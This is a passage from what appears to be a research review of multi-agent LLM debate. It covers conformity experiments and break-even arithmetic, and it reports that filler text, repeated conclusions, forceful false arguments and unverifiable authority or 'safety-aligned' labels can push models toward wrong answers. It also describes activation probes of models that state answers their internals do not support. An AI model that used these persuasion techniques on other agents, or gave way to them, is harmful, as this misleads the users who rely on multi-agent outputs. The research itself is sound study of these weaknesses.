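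Hao and colleagues tested a single round of discussion among copies of one model. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran three rounds with three copies of a model and got similar results. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B and by 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, though Llama's gain could be chance. They also compared debate with having a model revise its answers alone for the same number of rounds. Only Llama clearly did better with peers, because its accuracy dropped when it revised alone. All three models became more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

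*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) likewise reports that one round of debate changed results by 0.4 and 0.0 points on two datasets. It attributes this to the initial vote having already captured the available gain. In the experiments that include a plain vote or a reflection control, the most common result is a small gain or none, with a few serious losses among the weaker models.

### The break-even point

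If more than half of the initial answers are correct, debate can lose more correct answers than it gains, even when the share of wrong answers that agents correct is larger than the share of correct answers they abandon.

Let p be the share of answers that are correct before debate. Let h be the share of those correct answers that debate turns wrong (the harmful rate), and b the share of wrong answers that it turns right (the beneficial rate). After debate, the share of correct answers is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)b. Subtracting the original p leaves a change of

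(1 − p)b − ph.

Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − p)b is greater than ph, which means b/h must be greater than p/(1 − p). This threshold rises with p because a more accurate group has more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to fix. When half the answers are correct, b only has to exceed h. When 80% are correct, b has to be more than four times h, and when 90% are correct, more than nine times h.

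*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that 81.66% of MMLU answers were correct before an ordinary debate. Debate turned 14.85% of all answers from right to wrong and 6.11% from wrong to right. The agents therefore lost 18.2% of their correct answers (h = 14.85/81.66) and corrected 33.3% of their errors (b = 6.11/18.34). Accuracy fell to 72.9% even though the correction rate was nearly twice the loss rate. To break even, the agents would have had to correct 81% of their errors. The paper proposes a replacement for ordinary debate, so this baseline may be an unfavourable one, but that wouldn't affect the arithmetic.

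The same calculation applies to the results of Bertalanič and Fortuna. In the last round on hard MMLU questions, Ministral's agents fixed 17.7% of their wrong answers and lost 14.8% of their correct ones, and its teams did worse than with self-correction. About 60% of the answers were correct at that point, so the agents' accuracy fell by roughly two points in that round. This contradicts Bertalanič and Fortuna's conclusion that the vote must have discarded the agents' gains.

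Accuracy can also rise when agents lose a larger share of their correct answers than they fix of their wrong ones. When Hao and colleagues' agents reconsidered alone, they lost 452 of 1,918 correct answers (23.6%) and fixed 727 of 3,282 wrong ones (22.2%). Accuracy still rose by 5.3 points because most of the first answers were wrong. That was because the sample included only questions on which the copies had disagreed, and those tend to be hard.

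*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) reports that on AIME, a difficult maths competition, two forms of ordinary debate led correct agents to switch to wrong answers at a higher rate than they led wrong agents to switch to correct ones. Under those conditions, debate can raise the average agent's accuracy only if fewer than half of the answers are correct at the start.

Raising accuracy through debate is harder when the agents are already accurate. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models judged whether a student's solution was correct, given the reference answer. The best judge was right 89.6% of the time on its own, and debate lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. For debate to improve on that starting point, b has to be more than eight times h. Accurate agents can still gain from debate, however, because models also tend to give up fewer answers on questions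 they find easy. The three copies of GPT-4o-mini in Wynn and colleagues' experiment went from 94.0% to 94.4% on GSM8K.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

The break-even point depends on h and b, and two of the more careful experiments seem to disagree about which is larger. Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct, while Hao and colleagues found that corrections outpace harm once a correct peer is present. Much of the disagreement comes from the groups' different denominators and comparisons.

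The 349 corrections and 295 losses from strict conformity lead to quite different rates, depending on which agents one counts:

| Agents compared | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All that kept their answer when alone | 20.1% (295 of 1,466) | 19.3% (349 of 1,811) |
| Counting wrong agents only if a peer was correct | 20.1% (295 of 1,466) | 37.9% (349 of 920) |
| The same agents, with equal support from peers | 24.4% | 33.1% |

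The two raw rates are almost equal, but 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer, so they could not have adopted a correct answer from the group. Excluding those agents nearly doubles the beneficial rate.

The comparison is still uneven, because more than half of the correct agents had three of their four peers agreeing with them, and agents with that much support rarely change their answers. Fewer than a third of the wrong agents with a correct peer had that much support. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated both rates separately for agents with zero, one, two and three supporters, then averaged each using the same weights. The correction rate was 8.75 points higher than the rate of lost correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 13. When agents also read their peers' reasoning, the difference was 8.3 points.

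The first row of the table better reflects ordinary debate, in which many wrong agents have nobody to correct them. The last row is a fairer test of whether agents switch more readily to a right answer than to a wrong one when equal numbers hold each.

It does seem to have more pull, at least when a single peer disagrees. Where three peers backed the agent and one dissented, a correct dissenter won over 18.9% of wrong agents, while a wrong dissenter won over only 6.3% of correct ones. For agents with no support, the order was reversed. Correct agents standing alone gave up their answer for a peer's in 68.4% of cases, and wrong agents standing alone switched to the right answer in 60.1%. That gap could be chance, but it grew to 95.9% against 75.8% when agents read the reasoning as well. (A wrong agent standing alone did not always face a correct majority, since one correct peer was enough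 to include it.)

The unanimous conditions in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, where all six scripted peers gave the same answer, resemble this last situation. Unanimous wrong peers overturned 62.9% of correct answers, and unanimous correct peers fixed 51.5% of wrong ones. The two experiments therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because in both, a correct agent with no allies is at serious risk of switching to a wrong answer.

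The larger gap that Qu and colleagues emphasise depends on subtracting their split-peer baseline, which favours the right answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, that baseline creates the whole asymmetry. With unanimous peers, this model lost 95.5% of its correct answers and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones. But it fixed 55.6% of its wrong answers even with split peers, so unanimity could add less to that rate. The other three models lost correct answers at a higher rate than they fixed wrong ones, even without subtracting the baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 79.6% and 59.0%.

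The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two experiments. Scripted peers can supply the right answer to a question that the model could never solve. In a live debate among copies, a peer can be correct only if the model sometimes finds the answer by itself, so the wrong agents in Hao and colleagues' sample were often capable of finding it. Qu and colleagues also suggest that seeing an answer without reasoning may make a model doubt itself without helping it solve the problem. This can't explain the difference, since agents in Hao and colleagues' data gained more correct answers than they lost even when they saw only answers.

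Corrections were at least as frequent as losses in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that Hao and colleagues tried, but the difference was clearly beyond chance only for GPT-4o on the main benchmark. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 40 corrections and 39 losses, and Qwen3-Plus had 39 and 37.

The number of correct peers matters more than any general tendency to be misled. Hao and colleagues showed this by scripting the answers of four peers for 250 agents that had started out wrong. The share of agents that ended up right was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three. In the live debates, only 11.3% of the wrong agents that had kept their answer when alone faced a correct majority. Agents seldom receive good corrections in debates among copies of one model, so they could accept most of them and still improve little.

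### Where debate helps

The largest gains come from logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which the solver must identify each character as a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Teams of three or four agents, usually different models, first proposed a full solution. They then discussed the characters one at a time, and each agent could revise its view of a character before the group moved on. Finally, they voted on each character separately.

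| Characters in the puzzle | Group vote, before → after | Average agent, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 17% → 69% | 35% → 77% |
| 6 | 6% → 47% | 27% → 56% |
| 8 | 3% → 36% | 23% → 45% |

These gains are too large to be chance, but we don't know how much of them the peers caused. Wu and colleagues varied six features of the debate but never had agents work through the characters alone. A model working alone might also do much better if it had to check one character at a time, just as Qwen2.5-7B more than doubled its GSM-Hard score by revising without peers. The initial vote is also a weak baseline, because it was less accurate than the average agent. When a group votes on each character separately, two weak agents can outvote a strong one, and the combined answer can be one that no agent proposed.

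Agents that started in a wrong majority usually ended up wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right view of a character in 34.4% of these cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

Debate could still help because only 27% of the agents' initial solutions were correct. From that starting point, accuracy rises as long as b is more than about 0.37 times h. Agents can also check a proposed solution to these puzzles against the characters' statements, so a good argument is easier to recognise than it would be on a question of fact.

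The GSM8K results of Wynn and colleagues are consistent with this. Six of the ten groups improved on these problems, where an agent can follow another's working line by line. The biggest gain, from 88.4% to 92.8%, came when one GPT-4o-mini debated two copies of Llama. But an agent must be able to check the work. On GSM-Hard, where large numbers make the calculations much harder to follow, none of the three small models did better with peers than alone.

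Debate can also seem to help because of how researchers score the vote it is compared with. When answers are free text, agents often word the same answer differently, so no exact majority exists. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this happened on 23–58% of the questions in one free-text dataset. For Llama-3.3, debate beat the vote by 11.2 points when such questions counted as wrong, but debate lost by 2.0 points under more lenient scoring.

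A stronger argument for debate is that different models make different mistakes. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in another model's answers. If each pair had always settled on whichever member was right, it would have avoided 18% to 77% of its better member's mistakes. Copies of one model have less to gain from this, since they tend to fail on the same questions.

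Ordinary debate achieved this potential only in some pairs of models. When the two models were about equally good, a debate aimed at consensus beat both of them. When one was much better, the result was close to their average, because the stronger model gave up correct judgements to agree. Chen and colleagues then asked the models to supply missing evidence instead of seeking agreement, and left the verdict to a judge. This version beat a single model even when the single model could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, and the judge makes it a different procedure from the one that Du and colleagues introduced. Still, the result shows that when ordinary debate does poorly, other ways of letting models compare their answers do not necessarily do poorly too.

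## What in a peer's message moves a model?

The reasoning in a peer's message usually affects a model more than the bare answer does, but the length of the message and the label on it can matter too. These factors occur together in a live debate, because a peer that disagrees also sends a long argument. To separate their effects, experimenters rewrite the messages and measure how the model's answer changes.

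### Answers and reasons

Batra and colleagues did this with MAD Bench, a set of 2,400 questions they assembled to study debate. A third test knowledge and reasoning, a third concern values and moral judgement, and a third concern safety, such as harmful requests that a model should refuse. About 700 of the questions, including moral dilemmas and policy disputes, have no reference answer. A change of answer on these can't be scored as right or wrong, but it still shows that the peers had influence.

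Copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B debated these questions in threes, with little gain over a plain vote. To find out what had moved the agents, the experimenters took first-round cases in which at least one peer disagreed with the agent, and prepared four versions of the prompt. One contained the peers' full responses, one only their final-answer lines, one everything except those lines, and one no peers at all. Instead of letting the agent write a reply, they forced it to answer at once and read off the probability it gave each option. Their measure was

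log p(peer's answer) − log p(agent's previous answer).

On Qwen, the bare answers raised this difference by 0.59 and the reasoning by 1.31. Because these are logarithms, the answers multiply the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8 and the reasoning multiplies them by about 3.7. An agent that favoured its own answer by four to one would favour it by 2.2 to one after seeing only the answers, and would be close to even after reading only the reasoning. The two effects are roughly additive on Qwen, so the full message would leave the agent favouring the peer's answer by about five to three.

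The reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. Its share on Qwen was similar for questions about knowledge (66%), values (70%) and safety (72%). On Llama, the full message had a larger effect than the sum of its two parts' separate effects, and on Gemma it had a smaller one.

The answer and the reasoning aren't fully separated, though, because deleting the last line of a response often leaves the answer in the derivation above it. The reasoning is also much longer than a one-line answer, and Batra and colleagues did not compare it with an equally long text that contained no reasons. The 69% therefore includes any effect of length and of stating the answer in the derivation.

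Hao and colleagues kept the peer's answer fixed and varied the support for it. An agent received a question, a correct answer presented as its own earlier one, and a message from a single peer that gave a wrong option. The peer named the option, claimed that it was correct, added a generic argument, or added a wrong argument about the question itself. The generic arguments would fit any question. In one, the peer calls its option "a reasonable and appropriate choice" that nothing clearly rules out. The specific arguments, written by GPT-5.4, sound like an expert's. In one, the peer wrongly argues that a standard statistical model of market volatility captures the tendency of losses to raise volatility more than gains do.

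The table gives the share of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong option.

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The option alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| A generic argument | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates for GPT-4o are too high to apply to ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues picked the cases from questions on which GPT-4o agents seemed to drop correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. In 193 of the 500 cases, the peer's wrong option was also GPT-4o's actual first answer. The other two models received the same cases, which were not picked for those models' weaknesses, so comparing the rows is more informative than comparing the columns.

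All three models adopted a wrong answer more often, by 9 to 25 points, when the argument for it was about the question than when it was generic. The effect of a generic argument varied by model. Compared with simply claiming that the option was correct, it raised adoption by 13 points in GPT-4o, made no clear difference in Qwen3-Plus and halved the rate in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Hao and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o test with different materials, a generic argument added only 2 points over the bare option, and a specific one added another 12.

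Models respond to the content of an argument, but this doesn't mean they can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. In Hao and colleagues' live debates, the agents that yielded only after reading their peers' reasoning lost slightly more correct answers than they gained.

### Stated confidence

One might expect a peer that sounds sure of itself to be more persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite. In the Aarhus experiments, four peers gave the same wrong answer in plain words, with a declaration of certainty ("I am absolutely certain the answer is A") or with a short reason ("It aligns with the standard interpretation"). These are the shares of correct answers that the 23 models swapped for the peers' answer:

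| Four wrong peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Declared certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| One-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Declared certainty reduced yielding in 21 models on MMLU, 21 on GPQA and all 23 on SimpleQA. The one-line reason had a small and much less consistent effect. It increased yielding in 14 models on MMLU, 12 on GPQA and 16 on SimpleQA, and the first two counts are close to what chance would produce.

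Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence and asserted confidence as grounds for suspicion. The first claim is hard to support from their data, because the reason they used could accompany any answer. It resembles the generic arguments of Hao and colleagues, which also had mixed effects. The second claim has better support, but only for one wording. Four assistants that all say they are absolutely certain may simply look odd, and milder confidence might have a different effect. Qwen3-Plus, for example, adopted the wrong option in 37.8% of cases when the peer claimed it was correct, compared with 23.4% when the peer only named it. Qu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models followed peers that sounded more confident.

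Confident rhetoric can lead a model to choose a falsehood over the correct answer. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a setup in which two agents argue before a third, which acts as judge. One agent explains the correct answer concisely and must not use persuasive techniques. The other argues for a known falsehood in forceful, emotional language and must not express any doubt. Both have the same word limit, so neither can gain an advantage by writing more. The judge reads the two answers in random order, picks one and rates its own confidence from 1 to 5.

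This contest differs from the Aarhus experiment in two ways. The judge chooses between two texts, whereas each Aarhus model had already answered the question correctly on its own. The dishonest agent can also argue its case, whereas the Aarhus peers only stated how sure they were. The contest can't show how much of the falsehood's appeal comes from confidence, because the two agents' instructions also differ in emotion and willingness to persuade.

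The persuader's chance to argue probably matters more than the listener's role as judge, since argued falsehoods also persuade debate participants. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven models try to persuade one another on MMLU questions that the listener had answered correctly. They told the persuader to assume a wrong option was completely true, explain why it made sense and try to convince others. On a question about which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics, the persuader had to argue for humans. It pointed out that a virus must adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. The listener went over this argument in its own reasoning, stopped considering where the viruses came from and switched to humans.

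Across these pairings, weaker models were easier to persuade, but the strength of the persuading model made little difference. This suggests that a model doesn't need to be especially capable to write an argument that misleads another.

### Length

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and its developers can show this text to other agents or hide it. When Zhao and colleagues attached the persuader's thinking to its argument, the share of listeners that switched to the wrong answer rose by 21 points on average. To test whether the quality of the thinking was responsible, they kept the argument and replaced the thinking with other text, using one persuader (Hunyuan-7B) and one listener (Qwen2.5-7B).

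| What accompanied the argument | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Blank padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the question | 32.4% |

Meaningless filler produced about four fifths of the gain that the real thinking did. Longer filler worked better, with the rate rising from 47.0% at 20 tokens, hardly above the baseline, to 67.8% at 1,000 tokens.

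Repeating the conclusion worked better still, but the repetition was mostly unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test with the total length fixed at 362 tokens, the average length of the real thinking. A single extra statement of the conclusion, surrounded by padding, brought the rate to about 73%, and ten statements did no better. Placing the statement at the beginning, middle or end made little difference. The listener's attention weights, which govern how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output, fit this result. In one example, each token of the conclusion received about twenty times as much weight in the last layer as each token of the explanation. However, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, attention weights are weak evidence of what causes an answer.

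If filler can have most of the effect of real reasoning, a switch after a long argument is poor evidence that the model weighed the argument. Length is then also more likely to explain part of the 69% in MAD Bench.

But length doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. The replacement thinking came from Gemini-2.5-flash, which had also been asked to defend the wrong answer, and it made the listener less likely to switch than no thinking did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. They suggest elsewhere that a persuader's thinking can bring conflicting content into its argument. A capable model asked to defend a false answer may well note in its thinking that the answer is false. If that happened here, the listener was responding to the doubts it read, not to length alone.

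The filler results also come from a single pair of 7-billion-parameter models. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so a preference for either letter could have shifted the rates. Empty text that lengthens a message also persuades only some models. When the generic arguments in the experiment by Hao and colleagues added about 130 tokens to the peer's message, GPT-4o became more likely to adopt the peer's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash became less likely to.

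### Whose message it is

The same text can have a different effect depending on who the prompt names as its author. Batra and colleagues swapped an agent's previous response with a disagreeing peer's response, leaving the wording of both unchanged, so that the peer's text appeared as the agent's own and vice versa. The agent's preference moved toward the text labeled as its own, by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma, using the same logarithmic measure as before. This multiplies the odds by 2.1 to 3.7. As a control, they moved the agent's own labeled response to a different position in the prompt, which had almost no effect.

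The agents in this experiment are copies of one model, so an agent's own response is on average no more reliable than a peer's. The extra weight an agent gives its own response still protects it somewhat from being swayed by its peers. In most experiments with scripted majorities, the model lacks this protection because it doesn't see its earlier answer.

Descriptions of the peer matter too, and some are better evidence than others. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, and as having a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the models toward the peer's answer.

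| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From ordinary person to professor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| From poor to strong track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |

All three models gave more weight to a peer's track record than to its job title. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This ranking is sensible, because past accuracy on similar questions is more informative than a title. But the record was just a phrase in the prompt that the models had no way to check, so anyone who can write that phrase can make a peer more persuasive.

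Qu and colleagues tested labels that give even less information about accuracy, such as "team leader" and "research director". When peers were split, giving one of them such a label raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected, from 32.7% to 30.4%. Agreement among peers mattered far more than rank. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers without the label and only about 2 points more with it.

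In a second test, between one and five of the six peers had authority labels and backed one answer, while the rest backed another. With five labelled peers instead of one, models switched to the labelled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was correct and 28 points more often when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues read this as evidence that authority labels sway models whether or not the answer is correct. However, each added label also moved a peer to the labelled side, which grew from one peer to five. The experiment didn't test the same splits with unlabelled peers, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from authority.

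A label that places the peers in the model's own group can also influence the model. Soffer and colleagues varied the group that the model and its peers belonged to, and the peers all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the model yielded. When the prompt mentioned no groups, it yielded 13.3% of the time.

| How the prompt divided the participants | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group |
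| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary blue and green groups | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed their own group more than the other group in every case, although the effect was smaller than in people. In the human study that Soffer and colleagues adapted, subjects conformed 58% of the time with their own group, 8% with another group, and 32% when there were no groups.

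The evidence that models trust their own family is weaker than the paper's title, *LLMs Trust Their Own*, suggests. Ten of the 12 models yielded more to a majority from their own family, but the average increase of about 3 points was significant only when Soffer and colleagues left out Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that yielded less under every group label. Models yielded less to a majority from the other family, and this change was larger and significant, but the other family was always GPT. The models may have discounted GPT models specifically, or reacted to being told that the peers were different from them. The blue and green group labels support the second explanation, because they carried no information and still produced the largest drop. Human peers were the exception, since models yielded to them about as often as to peers with no group, perhaps because the models had assumed that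 unlabelled study participants were human.

Group labels also changed the effect of a dissenter who gave the right answer. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a dissenter from the same group made almost no difference, but one from the other group raised yielding from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the wrong majority came from the other group, a dissenter from the model's own group lowered yielding from 7.6% to 5.2%. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

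Soffer and colleagues also labelled the peers as "safety-aligned" or not, which has no obvious connection to their ability to answer science questions. Models yielded to wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the peers were labelled as safety-aligned and 6.2% of the time when they were labelled as not safety-aligned.

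## Has a model that yields changed its mind?

The text of a debate can't show whether a model that yields has accepted the group's answer or is only stating it, but measurements inside the model give some evidence. In several small and medium-sized models, the activations at the moment of yielding still contain a step toward the answer the model is giving up, although this is not the same as still believing it.

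Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which a person says what the group says, from private acceptance, in which the person comes to agree. To tell them apart, Asch could ask his subjects why they had gone along with the group. Another test is to remove the group and see whether the change lasts. This test doesn't work for a language model, because a debate doesn't change the model's parameters. Once the peers' messages are removed from the prompt, the model answers as it did before, however convincing the messages were.

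Asking the model why it switched only produces more text influenced by the same conversation. Suppose agent 2 in the cyclist example writes that it now sees why 25 km/h is correct. It could write this because it found the argument convincing, or merely because it is continuing a conversation in which everyone agrees.

### An intermediate step that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked at activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. They used statements that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify Spain, but it doesn't have to write "Spain". Scripted peers then all say Rome, which would be the right answer for a landmark in Italy. Ni and Zou tested whether the activations of a model that switches to Rome still point to Spain.

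Ni and Zou kept only statements that the model completed correctly on its own and whose two steps it could also complete separately. Only 3–9% of the 45,595 statements in their main source met these conditions, depending on the model. Three peers then repeated the same wrong answer, and a moderator asked the model to complete the statement again, with its first answer still visible. Ni and Zou took their reading just before the model began its second answer, so nothing it wrote afterwards could affect the result.

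Ni and Zou had first tried to read the model's preferred answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter. To check this method, they had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer. The method should still have ranked the model's own letter first, but it did so in none of 1,000 cases. Because it missed a difference between the stated and preferred answers that they knew was there, they couldn't use it to detect unknown differences, so they switched to the unstated step.

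### Turning activations into words

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The Jacobian lens translates these activations into words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that it was using "spider" to reach its answer.

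The lens is imprecise. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it names only concepts that have a single token and lists them without showing how they relate. That paper mainly studied large commercial models and leaves open whether small ones are organised in the same way. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis, interprets a reading as an average over what the model is expected to write next. A reading of "Spain" therefore means that the model is in a state that tends to lead to the word, not that it holds any particular claim about Spain to be true.

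Ni and Zou counted how often the intermediate step appeared among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated place never mentioned in the conversation. A score of 0 means the step appeared as often as the unrelated place, and a score of 1 means the step always appeared and the unrelated place never did.

### What remained after yielding

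The table shows how often each model yielded to three peers and, when it did, the score for the original step. The last two columns come from a control in which Ni and Zou hid the model's first answer.

| Model | Yielded, first answer visible | Score | Yielded, first answer hidden | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
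| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer in view, three of the four models still represented the original step when they yielded, but Llama barely did. Compared with the same questions when the peers agreed with the model, yielding weakened the signal for that step by about a tenth in Qwen3.5-4B and by half in Qwen3.6-27B, and left it close to zero in Llama.

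The high score of 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B rests on only 54 cases, because this model seldom yielded. The traces are also faint. If the step had to appear among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score would fall to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.00 for the other three models. An older method, the logit lens, which reads each layer as if it were the last, scored at most 0.06 in the same layers. That gap is partly due to how Ni and Zou chose the layers, since for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama they picked ones where the Jacobian lens had already done better on separate practice questions.

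The models that yielded also represented the step behind the peers' answer, which no peer had mentioned. The step's score was 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B. Ni and Zou don't claim that the models inferred the step from the answer. The answer determines the step only in questions about capitals, and three of the four models never yielded on those. Most of the cases concerned people's birthplaces or universities, where the answer was usually a country and the step a city. Many cities fit "Italy", so a model may only have associated a particular one with the answer.

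### Hiding the model's first answer

The word "Madrid" in the model's first answer could be enough to make it represent "Spain". To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with the words "(answer submitted)" and repeated the test. All four models, including Llama, still represented the original step when they yielded. The same was true when the model hadn't answered before hearing from its peers. A model can therefore work out the step from the question alone while stating an answer that doesn't follow from that step.

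Hiding a model's own earlier answer had a large effect on how often it yielded. Qwen3.5-4B yielded on 8% of questions when the answer was visible and 89% when it was hidden, although only the text of that one turn changed. Llama's rate fell from 90% to 71% when the answer was hidden, so seeing its own answer doesn't always protect a model. Yielding rates from scripted experiments that leave out the earlier answer could therefore be far from those in a debate that shows it.

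### A represented step is not a belief

Another possible explanation for these readings is more mundane. The question is still in the prompt, and a model processing a question about the country where the Sagrada Familia is located may retrieve "Spain" regardless of the answer it then gives.

One control counts against this. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when they answered alone. When a coordinator ordered them to give a prescribed answer regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. Reading the question is therefore not enough to produce a strong signal, and the step seems to appear mostly when a model works out an answer for itself.

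In the same control, the original step almost disappeared in three of the four models, even though an order gives a model no reason to think the prescribed answer is true. A low score, such as Llama's 0.03 under peer pressure, is therefore no evidence that peers convinced the model.

As Ni and Zou say, a high score doesn't establish that the model still believes its first answer, either. Someone choosing between two answers may have the reasons for both in mind and sincerely pick the second. The models that yielded did represent both steps on average, though Ni and Zou did not test whether the same agent represented both at once.

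Showing that the model can still use the step would be better evidence. In an exploratory test, Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the pattern for the original step in models that had yielded, and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. In Qwen3.5-4B it did in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a difference that could be chance. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although strengthening the original answer itself worked in all four models. Ni and Zou also chose the strength of the intervention after seeing the results. The test is fairly good evidence that one 4-billion-parameter model could still reach its first answer through the original step after it yielded, but it doesn't show that the model privately preferred that answer.

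A stronger test of belief would be to ask the model other questions that depend on the same step, such as the official language of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. In Anthropic's experiments, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed a model's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. If a model answered Rome and then gave answers that fit Spain and not Italy, it would be much harder to say that the model had changed its mind.

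### Answers fixed before the reasoning

An agent that changes its answer in a debate usually writes an explanation before giving the new answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether the explanation produces the change. They took responses from the MAD Bench debates in which an agent had switched, removed the agent's own reasoning, and forced it to answer immediately after reading its peers' responses. They did the same with switches made by agents that had reconsidered alone. The table shows how often the forced answer matched the answer the agent had originally switched to.

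| Model | Switched after reading peers | Switched without peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Some difference is to be expected, because a debating agent can find the new answer in its peers' messages, while an agent working alone has to come up with it. The gap was about as large when Batra and colleagues compared only questions that had switches in both conditions, so it isn't due to different questions producing switches in each.

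They ran two further controls on Qwen. One replaced the agent's reasoning with a neutral sentence, "Let me work through this carefully", repeated to the same length. The gap between the two conditions remained, at 47 points, so the result doesn't depend on how much text comes before the answer. The other control inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different question, and the gap shrank from 43 points to under 5.

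Batra and colleagues conclude from the second control that reasoning on an unrelated topic doesn't preserve the effect. But the effect shrank mostly because matches among the agents without peers rose from about 22% to 48%. Matches among the debating agents fell only from about 65% to 53%. Perhaps the unrelated text made agents less likely to repeat their previous answer. Many MAD Bench questions have only two options, so an agent that drops its old answer gives the new one by default. This makes the second control harder to interpret than the first.

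An answer that is fixed early can still be sincere. The agent has already read its peers' arguments, and a good one could convince it before it writes a word. But the result weakens the written explanation as evidence of what caused the switch. If an agent writes that it rechecked the calculation and found its mistake, the new answer may have been settled before the recheck began.

The agent's own reasoning can still matter. In about a third of the switches on Qwen and half of those on Gemma, the forced answer differed from the one the agent eventually gave.

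### Where peer pressure acts in the network

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) traced the influence of peers through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 400 humanities questions on which the model, answering alone, gave the right option a probability above 80%. They then added messages in which three other models argued for the same wrong option. These messages lowered the probability of the right option by an average of 76 percentage points.

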